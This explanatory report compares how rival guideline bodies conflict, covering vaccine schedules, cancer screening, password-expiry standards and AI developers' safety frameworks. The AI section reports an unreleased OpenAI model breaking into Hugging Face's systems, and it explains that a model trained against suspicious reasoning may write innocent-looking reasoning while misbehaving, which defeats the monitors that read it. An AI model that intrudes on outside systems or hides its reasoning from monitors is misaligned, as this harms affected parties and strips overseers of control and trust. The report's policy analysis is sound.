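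Trump justified separate shots by citing claims that some vaccines are dangerous when given to children together, but acknowledged that he had no evidence for those claims. He also brought up autism at the signing, although large studies have repeatedly found no causal link between vaccines and autism. Jan Carney, president of the American College of Physicians, warned that more appointments would mean more copayments and make it harder to keep children fully protected.

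The CDC has been unable to make new recommendations in the usual way. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the agency's vaccine decision-making had "ground to a halt" by late September. The committee has not met since December 2025 and has canceled three meetings. The task force missed its November 8 deadline, and the CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, said on November 12 that its report was still in federal clearance. The CDC invited nominations for new committee members on October 30 and scheduled the next meeting for February 24 to 26, 2027. These dates come from Jaxen, in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter sympathetic to Kennedy's aims. As of early December, Kennedy had still not seated replacement members.

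The freeze that protects older vaccines also holds back new ones. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration approved Moderna's flu vaccine, the first to use mRNA, for adults aged 50 and over. The committee has not recommended it, so private insurers do not have to pay for it. Pharmacists in some states can give only vaccines the committee has recommended, so they may be unable to offer it. A new childhood vaccine would face the same obstacle.

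### Why this is a different kind of conflict

The AAP's main complaint is that the health department skipped the evidence review. In the mammogram dispute, the USPSTF and ACP reviewed much the same trials under published rules, and neither accuses the other of skipping that step. For the January memorandum, O'Neill relied on talks with health officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark, consultations within the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration, and a review of other countries' practices. The department says it also evaluated clinical evidence. But there was no committee vote or completed framework for each vaccine, so an outsider cannot easily trace why the CDC downgraded one vaccine and kept another.

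Comparing how the two sides weighed benefits and harms, as researchers do with other guidelines, might explain the HPV disagreement but is of limited use for most of the other vaccines. For those, the AAP was defending recommendations that the old committee had already reviewed, while the department argued that the United States recommended too many vaccines overall.

The CDC also has powers that the AAP lacks. Its recommendations affect what insurers must cover, which vaccines poor children get free and what some pharmacists may give. The AAP can only persuade doctors, states and insurers, or sue. Congress kept mammograms covered for women in their forties after the 2009 downgrade, but no such law protects a child's access to a vaccine that the CDC stops recommending altogether. So far the AAP has done well with persuasion and lawsuits, but its success in court depends on a preliminary ruling.

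### Has vaccination changed?

The split may have made some parents doubt vaccines that both sides still recommend, but its effect is hard to isolate. Vaccination rates and trust were already falling between 2020 and 2024, before the two bodies disagreed. The CDC's shorter schedule was in force for ten weeks before Murphy suspended it, and many states and doctors never used it. A fall in rotavirus or hepatitis B vaccination during 2026 could come from the schedule, Kennedy's public statements, the longer trend, or all three.

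As with mammograms after 2009, behavior may change less than opinion, because parents get their children's vaccines through pediatricians, most of whom seem to have kept to the older advice. But a small decline can do more harm when the disease is infectious. If vaccination falls by a few percentage points in one community, measles can spread there, including to babies too young for the vaccine. Lawrence Gostin, a global health law professor at Georgetown University, predicted after the August order that major outbreaks were inevitable and that some children would die. Whether he is right depends on how many parents skip or delay shots.

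The federal data that would help answer the question have become less reliable. A review published in January 2026 examined 82 CDC databases that the agency used to update at least monthly. It found unexplained interruptions in 38 of them, most lasting six months or longer. Nearly 90% of the interrupted databases included information on vaccination.

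## How have conflicts between guideline bodies been settled?

Guideline bodies seldom sue each other, although the AAP took its dispute with the CDC to court. More often, they write one guideline together, a third organization chooses among their guidelines, new research narrows their disagreement, or an insurer or legislature makes one recommendation the default. In medicine, these methods have mostly produced partial or temporary agreement. A computer security dispute over whether people should have to change their passwords regularly has come closer to a full settlement.

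### Writing one guideline together

*Screening and Surveillance for the Early Detection of Colorectal Cancer* (Levin, Lieberman and colleagues, 2008) was the first colorectal cancer screening guideline that cancer, gastroenterology and radiology groups issued jointly. The groups were the American Cancer Society, the American College of Radiology and the US Multi-Society Task Force on Colorectal Cancer, which represents three gastroenterology societies. To the options for average-risk adults from age 50, they added a stool test for tumor DNA and CT colonography, which builds a picture of the bowel from X-ray scans. According to the American Cancer Society, the guideline was also the first to recommend tests that find polyps over other tests, because doctors can remove these growths before they turn into cancer.

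According to NEJM Clinician, specialties write guidelines together partly because they hope to create "an aura of consensus" that will persuade primary care doctors and patients to take up screening. The chair of the radiologists' colon cancer committee said in Diagnostic Imaging's *CT colonography experts assess new screening guidelines* that it was "quite a feat to keep everyone at the table".

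The USPSTF was not one of the partners, and it agreed with only part of the result. USPSTF (2008) gave an A to screening from 50 to 75 with any of three older methods: a test for hidden blood in the stool, sigmoidoscopy (a camera examination of the lower bowel) or colonoscopy (the same for the whole bowel). It gave an I statement to both new tests. The two guidelines agreed on when to start and on the older tests, but the societies' list included CT colonography, while the USPSTF took no position on it. The USPSTF also gave stool blood tests the same A as colonoscopy, although these tests mainly find cancer and the societies preferred tests that find polyps.

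The joint guideline settled the disagreement among the groups that wrote it, which made it harder for a doctor to cite one specialty's advice against another's. It could not bind a panel with stricter rules of evidence. Joint guidelines also last only as long as the partners want them. The JNC's blood pressure reports ended when the sponsoring agency withdrew, and the shared vaccine schedule ended after 30 years when the government changed its position on the vaccines.

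### Letting a third body choose

ACP often issues a "guidance statement", which rates other bodies' guidelines instead of starting from the trials. EBSCO's *Forty to fifty shades of grey* describes how it did this for mammograms in 2019:

1. ACP searched the literature and chose seven guidelines, from the USPSTF, the American College of Radiology, the American Cancer Society, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (an alliance of cancer centers), the WHO and the Canadian task force.
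2. Five authors separately scored each one on its editorial independence, its usefulness in the clinic and the evidence behind each recommendation.
3. They gave the most weight to the guidelines with the highest scores, which were those of the USPSTF, the American Cancer Society and the Canadian task force.
4. ACP's guidelines committee wrote its own advice, with comments from members and the public.

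The scores could eliminate weak guidelines but not settle the dispute, because the three best guidelines gave different advice for women in their forties. All seven groups had considered the same trials. The cancer society found a 15% reduction in deaths, and the USPSTF estimated a 12% reduction for women aged 39 to 49, though its estimate was uncertain. EBSCO exaggerates the gap by saying the USPSTF found no reduction. The panels had similar estimates but disagreed about what to recommend, and a score for editorial independence can't resolve that.

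In 2019, ACP's conclusion was close to the USPSTF's, so the appraisal mostly added support to one side. ACP became a rival when the USPSTF moved its starting age to 40 in 2024. For their 2026 update, Qaseem and colleagues again worked from guidelines by national bodies around the world, and ACP kept its advice to discuss screening before starting it in the forties. It now disagrees with a guideline that it had ranked among the best. Whenever a guideline that an appraiser relied on changes, the appraiser has to either follow the change or defend its own position.

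Some appraisers score existing guidelines without giving advice of their own, which avoids adding another rival. *Where Clinical Practice Guidelines Go Wrong* (Barry, Cosgrove and Slawson, 2022) recommends a free library run by ECRI, a nonprofit, that publishes a scorecard for each guideline. It also recommends G-TRUST, a short checklist that doctors can fill in themselves, although researchers have done little to validate it. These tools help doctors discard badly made guidelines but are less useful when two well-made guidelines conflict.

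### Waiting for new evidence

New research helped the 2008 colorectal partners agree. In the National CT Colonography Trial, 2,512 people without symptoms at 15 American centers had a CT scan of the bowel and then a colonoscopy, so that researchers could compare the findings. NEJM Clinician reports that early access to the results was instrumental in the gastroenterologists' decision to accept the scan. The American College of Radiology, another of the partners, ran the trial through its research network.

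The USPSTF found the same evidence insufficient that year. A trial of this design can show how many growths a scan detects, but not whether screening with it prevents deaths, the kind of outcome the USPSTF weighs most heavily. The panel's 2016 update listed CT colonography and a newer stool DNA test among the acceptable ways to screen, so the two sides' lists largely matched after eight years.

Rival bodies can all respond to new evidence and still disagree as much as before. In 2014, family physicians accepted a systolic blood pressure target of under 150 mm Hg for a 72-year-old, while the cardiology societies kept theirs at 140. By 2025, after SPRINT and other trials, the family physicians' guideline called for under 140 and the cardiologists' for under 130. Both targets had dropped by 10 points, but the gap remained because each side weighed the benefits and harms in the new trials the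 same way it had before.

### Making one recommendation the default

A payer or a legislature can settle a conflict in practice by choosing which recommendation insurance coverage will follow. Congress, for insurance purposes, set aside the 2009 downgrade of mammograms for women in their forties. This protected those women from bills, but the guideline bodies went on disagreeing about what to advise them.

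Payers may also follow none of the guideline bodies. The Gray Sheet's *Updated colorectal cancer screening guidelines* (2008) reports that Exact Sciences, which made the stool DNA test PreGen-Plus, praised the joint colorectal guideline. But the Food and Drug Administration had warned the company the previous October that the test needed regulatory review, and in January the agency that runs Medicare had proposed not to cover it. Medicare patients who followed the societies' advice could have been billed for the test.

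### Password expiry: a settlement in engineering

Password expiry rules make people choose a new password at fixed intervals, typically every 90 days. Security staff expected the rules to limit how long a stolen password stayed useful and to leave attackers too little time to try every possible password. By 2010 the rules had been standard practice for over 25 years, but nobody had measured whether they kept thieves out.

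In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) used records from the University of North Carolina, where everyone had to change their password every three months. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, each with between 4 and 15 successive passwords, and worked out 31,075 of them. They then tried to guess later passwords from an old one, as a thief might.

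People under pressure to change a password tend to edit the old one, for instance by turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". The researchers listed hundreds of such edits and wrote a program to try the most successful ones first. Among the 7,752 accounts they could use, the results were:

- With unlimited guesses, as when a thief holds a stolen encrypted file, the program found the later password in 41% of accounts. Each success took under three seconds on average.
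- On a live login page, which may lock after a few errors, it succeeded in 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average.
- Where the owner had already edited an old password this way, the unlimited attack succeeded in 63% of accounts.

The program broke about 40% of the accounts with the strongest passwords. That was fewer than the 54% it broke in the weakest fifth but more than the 22% it broke in the second-weakest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard on a good password are reluctant to start again from scratch.

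The 41% is probably too high for the university as a whole, because the study left out accounts for which the researchers could not work out a usable password. Even if the program had failed on all of those, it would still have broken about 31%. The study came from one university and had no comparison group without expiry, so it can't show whether forced changes lead people to pick weaker passwords in the first place. Expiry did some good, since the thief failed in most accounts, but much less than the rule's supporters had assumed. Many thieves also don't need 90 days. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) cites a security firm's finding that attackers used half of stolen logins within 12 hours.

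In June 2017, NIST advised that organizations "SHOULD NOT" require periodic password changes, but must force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. EDUCAUSE Review's *Time for Password Expiration to Die* (2017) noted that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also advised against expiry. The article argued that 90-day changes gave an illusion of security, and that high-risk accounts needed multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code or a hardware key.

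The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which businesses that handle card payments have to meet, still required a password change every 90 days. A retailer could not simply adopt NIST's advice and pass its card audit. The council that writes the standard, PCI SSC, replied in *Can organizations use alternative password management methods to meet PCI DSS* that a business could drop expiry if it documented other controls that achieved the same purpose. It argued that dropping expiry and changing nothing else would not meet the intent of either PCI DSS or NIST's guidance.

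The council had a good point, because NIST's advice came with requirements to reject commonly used or stolen passwords and to limit wrong guesses. A company that took only the convenient part would have been less secure than NIST intended. But the council's answer put the burden of proof on the business, and many would have found it easier to keep the 90-day rule than to persuade an auditor.

In early 2020, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) dropped its advice to change passwords regularly. It told organizations to look for signs of stolen passwords instead, such as logins from two places at once, and to consider regular changes only if they couldn't do this. To see what companies did, Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed some through the BSI's newsletter in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and compared them with companies they had reached the same way in 2019.

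| Share of companies | 2019 (54 companies) | 2023 (80 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Described a password expiry rule | 72.2% | 35.0% |
| Required a change every 90 days | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| Stated that they had no expiry | 1.9% | 22.5% |
| Required two-factor login | 22.2% | 51.2% |

The first row compares answers to the same open question about password policy, and some companies with expiry did not think to mention it. When the researchers also asked directly about expiry in 2023, 45% of companies had it. If companies forgot to mention it at the same rate in 2019, the share fell from about 82% to 45%. Either way, it fell by about half in a little over three years. The samples were small and made up of volunteers who read a government security newsletter, so the typical German company probably changed more slowly. Even among these readers, a quarter did not know about the new advice eight months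 after it came out.

In 2023, 36 participants explained why their companies kept password expiry. Seventeen gave security as the reason, about half of them in vague terms. Five cited official requirements, four their chief executive or internal policy, three their customers and four a lack of alternatives. One company kept its rule "contrary to the recommendation of the IT sec [department]". Another was dropping expiry, but "the auditor still has to be convinced". Some participants named the payment card standard. Gerlitz and colleagues conclude that when institutions contradict each other, administrators have to decide which guideline to follow or how to combine them, but in this survey a customer, regulator or chief executive had often decided for them.

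**Where the standards stand now.** Both sides have changed their rules:

| Body | Earlier rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Organizations should not require periodic changes (2017) | Organizations must not require them, but must force a change after evidence of theft (2025) |
| PCI DSS | Change every 90 days (version 3.2.1) | Change every 90 days or analyze accounts continuously for signs of trouble, and only where a password is the sole proof of identity (version 4) |
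| BSI | Change at appropriate intervals (2019) | Avoid changes based on time alone (since 2020) |

NIST strengthened its wording from "SHOULD NOT" to "SHALL NOT" in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), after a revision that it says took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments. The card standard moved toward NIST. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Goodbye PCI DSS 3.2.1, Hello PCI DSS 4.0* explains that the 90-day rule no longer applies to systems with multi-factor authentication, and PCI SSC confirms this in its FAQs. The rule has widened in one respect. According to PCI SSC, until March 31, 2025, service providers whose customers logged in with only a password had to advise them on when to change it. Those customers' accounts must now have either 90-day password changes or continuous analysis.

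A business can now satisfy both NIST and the card standard by adding a second factor or by monitoring its accounts. The two still conflict for a business that relies on passwords alone and has no monitoring, because the card standard then requires the periodic password changes that NIST forbids.

The settlement worked because both sides had the same goal. The card standard's stated objective, reproduced in WithPCI's *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor*, is that nobody should be able to use a stolen password indefinitely. NIST wanted that too, and a second factor prevents it better than password expiry does. No similar solution exists for mammograms, where no available test satisfies both the cautious panel and the eager one.

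Old advice also persists after guideline bodies drop it. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still thought the agency recommended password expiry. RUB's *Why the "Change Your Password Day" is Outdated* (2025) notes that media outlets still urge people to change their passwords every February 1.

### Should medical bodies have to agree?

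The case for tolerating disagreement is strongest when panels have read the same trials and weigh them differently, as with mammograms for women in their forties. A single national answer would impose one panel's values on everyone and falsely suggest that science had settled the question. Pressure to agree can also make advice vaguer, as it did in the experiment by Paul Shekelle's team. Disagreement also lets researchers compare the results of following different advice. Barry and colleagues cite a registry of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Following the European cardiologists' advice on blood-thinning drugs was associated with nearly three times the risk of bleeding, compared with following the American chest physicians, who did not recommend the drugs for older people with no other major risk factors. However, the comparison leaves out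 the strokes that the drugs are meant to prevent, and the patients were not randomly assigned.

The opposing argument is that when two respected guidelines conflict, whoever has the most to gain gets to choose between them. The maker of a test can cite the panel that recommends it, an insurer can cite the one that doesn't, and a specialist can follow the society whose advice brings in more patients. Patients rarely know enough to object. Similarly, customers and executives could insist that passwords expire while employees put up with the inconvenience.

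But agreement doesn't remove these interests. The 2008 colorectal guideline included a test that radiologists perform and preferred the kind of test that gastroenterologists perform. The evidence may have justified both choices, but a reader of the joint document couldn't tell how much bargaining had influenced them.

Barry and colleagues want guideline panels to fix the flaws in their process that lead to conflicting advice. The likely causes they list include expert guesswork, extrapolation beyond the people studied, panels without patients or primary care doctors, and financial interests. These are good reasons to distrust a guideline, and fixing them would remove some conflicts. But the list also includes differences in how much panels value particular outcomes, and a better process won't make those panels agree. Each panel could publish how many deaths it expects to prevent and how many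 harms it would accept in exchange, so that doctors could see whether the panels disagree about the facts. The USPSTF comes close to this for mammograms, but ACP has not stated how many false alarms would be too many.

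## Where do labs, standards bodies and safety institutes disagree on AI safety practice?

Companies that build the most capable AI models work under safety rules from several sources. They write some themselves, governments and standards bodies publish others, and a few are law. Medical panels mostly disagree about how to weigh the same trials. AI safety has no comparable trials, so the rule-writers disagree about more basic questions, such as which dangers to measure and whether one company should stop when its rivals carry on.

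### Who issues the rules, and what force they have

Most of the detailed rules come from the developers. The number of companies with a frontier safety framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, 2025). Two of the most detailed are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A company can rewrite its framework at any time. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

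| Issuer | Document | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The company's own policy |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), under revision | The company's own policy |
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework (first issued January 2023) | Voluntary |
| ISO | ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) | Voluntary, but auditors can certify a company against it |
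| European Union | Code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Voluntary to sign, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is law |
| California | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Law, with fines |
| White House and six companies | Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Voluntary |

The NIST and ISO documents mostly describe how an organization should manage risk, for example by assigning responsibility and keeping records. Neither sets a level of ability at which a developer must hold a model back. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards to accompany the AI Act. In 2025, the American AI safety institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, and the British one became the UK AI Security Institute.

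The laws rely heavily on the companies' own documents. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), signatories of the EU code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Because vague promises are harder to break than precise ones, the fines give companies a reason to write vaguely.

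The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It includes no penalties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

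People also disagree about who should write such a law. Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic earlier in the autumn would have overridden much state law, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Practice by practice

Nearly all the disagreements between labs, standards bodies and safety institutes involve contradiction, difference of strength or silence, which are three of the five kinds of disagreement between medical guidelines. When two documents differ only in strength, a developer can satisfy both by meeting the stricter one.

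| Practice | How the documents differ | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for cyberattacks | OpenAI has one and Anthropic does not | Silence |
| Threshold for AI that escapes human control | Cohere rejects the category and several other developers track it | Contradiction |
| Threshold for automated AI research | Anthropic's trigger is a doubling of the pace of progress and OpenAI's is a fivefold speedup | Strength |
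| Stopping training or release | OpenAI requires safeguards first, while Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | Strength |
| Effect of a rival's conduct | Both companies allow for it, under different conditions | Strength |
| External evaluation | The EU code requires it with exceptions, California requires disclosure, and Anthropic requires it in narrow cases | Strength |
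| Reporting incidents to authorities | The EU code and California set deadlines and Anthropic's policy has no rule | Silence |
| Protecting model weights | Anthropic recommends more for the industry than it promises to do itself | Strength |
| Training on a model's written reasoning | OpenAI proposes a related test and Anthropic's policy has no rule | Silence |

When two AI safety documents differ, a developer can usually follow the stricter one safely, because stricter safeguards mostly add expense and delay. Anthropic argues, however, that the world may be less safe if a careful company falls behind. Doctors can't safely default to doing more, because an extra biopsy or blood pressure drug can hurt the patient.

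### Which abilities count as dangerous?

Developers agree most about biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it gives significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team developing a new weapon could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

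OpenAI also tracks cyberattacks, and in September 2026 it placed its Astra model at its top level, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines that level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, and no particular level of hacking ability triggers stronger safeguards under its policy, though Anthropic can still analyze the danger in its regular risk reports.

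Labs disagree about whether to track the risk of AI systems acting on their own or copying themselves. Google DeepMind and OpenAI track several versions of this risk. Cohere, a Canadian developer, considered it and left it out because it judged the research immature and often unclear about how harm would occur. Cohere is right that the evidence is thin, but its position resembles a medical panel giving a grade D, which recommends against an intervention, where an I statement, which says the evidence is insufficient to judge, would fit better. Weak evidence of a danger does not show that the danger is small.

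Both Anthropic and OpenAI have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because a company could lose track of a technology that improves itself. They define the threshold differently. Under Anthropic's policy, a company reaches it in either of two ways:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five.
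2. AI progress reaches double the rate expected without AI's help, also double the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations, and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace of progress means. If in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the gain is ninefold. At double the pace, a company makes two normal years of progress in one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

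OpenAI reserves its Critical level for a research agent better than any human scientist, or for a full generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of research, it would meet Anthropic's second test but not OpenAI's speed test.

In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its test so that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it by about as much, leaving the overall pace steady. It reasons that a steady trend may well stay steady. But the offsetting factors could ease later, and by then the company would already depend on AI for much of its research. Anthropic also admits that it has been slow to notice acceleration and might be again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the company's stock market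 filing. In early November, Anthropic had not placed any current model over the threshold but expected that it might soon reach that point.

OpenAI has proposed a different measure for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, based largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that on average gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Perplexity takes little computation and is hard to dispute for a single model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come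 from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A regulator that relied on perplexity alone would probably miss some of the most important recent improvements, which is presumably why OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

### When to stop, and whether a rival's conduct matters

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) replaced that version on February 24, 2026. The new policy lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

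Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while others went on, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It now makes three promises about competitors, the first two of which apply only to models past its automated research threshold:

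- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards and delay until it does.
- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

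Anthropic does not promise to delay in the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. It writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the risk report, and the company must publish how it compares itself with competitors. These requirements are real checks, but the company still makes the decision. Nathan Calvin, one of Anthropic's critics, lists the loss of the unconditional commitment among his main complaints, according to thezvi.

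On paper, OpenAI's framework is stricter. A model at its High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical needs them during development as well. But The Decoder reports that since 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as this does not raise the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the changes, and that several praised the company for publishing the update at all.

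The case for such clauses depends on the untested assumption that a safety team does more good inside a leading company than outside one. Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company may loosen its rules because another has, standards could weaken across the industry without any single company deciding to lower them. OpenAI's condition about overall risk limits this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

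The EU code's provisions on stopping do not mention a competitor's lead. Signatories are to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria each company defines for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic say they would prefer rules that bind everyone. In September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company expects them to prevent fragmented national rules and solve the problem of acting alone.

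### External evaluation

The documents differ most in how strongly they call for outside evaluation. The EU code requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model that poses systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. A company can skip this if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organizations have the skills to test such models.

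Anthropic intends to get outside reviews of its risk reports routinely, but its policy requires one only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits so much that an outside reader could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. As of early November, no current model had passed the threshold. That may have changed, since Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a secondhand summary of a Financial Times story, reported on November 19 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

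When a review does take place, the reviewer is in a fairly strong position under the policy. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They see nearly everything and are asked to publish their findings, including any criticism, within 30 days. The rules cover financial and personal conflicts of interest but not intellectual ones, which the cardiology societies' screening of their 2017 panel also left out. Anthropic also picks the reviewers, with the trust's approval.

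About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe. An evaluator embedded in the company, with access like an employee's, could see more than either kind of reviewer. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators and has begun working with them, but its earlier July policy does not include this commitment.

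### Incidents, model weights and written reasoning

The EU code and California's law both call for developers to report serious incidents to the government, but their deadlines differ. The code allows 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days in general and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also define an incident differently, so a company has to check each event against both definitions. Anthropic's policy has a procedure for staff to report breaches of the policy inside the company, but none for reporting accidents to the authorities. Anthropic writes that it handles legal requirements in separate documents.

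**Model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic recommends that every developer of a model past the automated research threshold, or past Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, reach roughly "RAND SL4", the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. This level should withstand most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations. For itself, Anthropic promises to maintain its current protections and fund ambitious security research. It also recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including a company's chief executive. In 2025, its own security standard did not require protection against sophisticated insiders, because it judged that theft by a few employees added little to the risks that models then posed.

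Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of deception. If training punishes suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway, which would make the monitor useless. Anthropic's policy has no rule on whether training may act on this text. OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the first of its proposed industry limits to depend on whether developers can still monitor a model. A company could pass such a test and still train on the reasoning, as long as monitoring kept working. Developers therefore have the goal of keeping models monitorable, but no shared rule about the training method most likely to undermine it.

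### One new model in Europe and the United States

Suppose a company builds a model significantly more capable than any it has released, and starts selling it in the European Union and the United States in the same week. The table shows who has to evaluate it.

| Document | Who evaluates | When | How independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The company and qualified outside evaluators, with the two exceptions | Before sale, with a report to the AI Office | Independent of the company |
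| California's SB 53 | The company, under its own published framework | By the time of release, with a public summary | No outside evaluation required, but the company must disclose any that took place |
| Anthropic's policy, if the company is Anthropic | Its own experts, and outside reviewers in the narrow cases above | An analysis when it releases the model, and a full risk report every three to six months | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision |
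| OpenAI's framework, if the company is OpenAI | Its own staff, who report on capabilities and on safeguards | Before release, with both reports published at launch | The company makes the final decision |

One good evaluation could satisfy every row if the company hired outside evaluators early enough to finish before the launch, sent the full report to Brussels and published a summary for California. A company that did only what California requires could release the model in the United States with no outside testing, but it could not sell the model in Europe as a signatory of the code. A company that operates in Illinois also has to check that state's Senate Bill 315.

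The accord's external auditor is hard to place in the table because no law requires companies to keep the commitment. Amodei's proposals would close part of the gap between the US and Europe. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and risk assessments that also cover models a company uses only internally.

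### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

In the most systematic comparison of the developers' documents, from December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% and weighted the four groups of criteria equally. One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored the fourth, on governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

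Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. OpenAI was second with 33%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best framework on every criterion:

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
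| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries, such as appointing an executive responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis had the lowest top score of any area, which suggests that nobody in the industry does it well. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. This weakens the EU code's approach to stopping, which depends on each company having such a definition.

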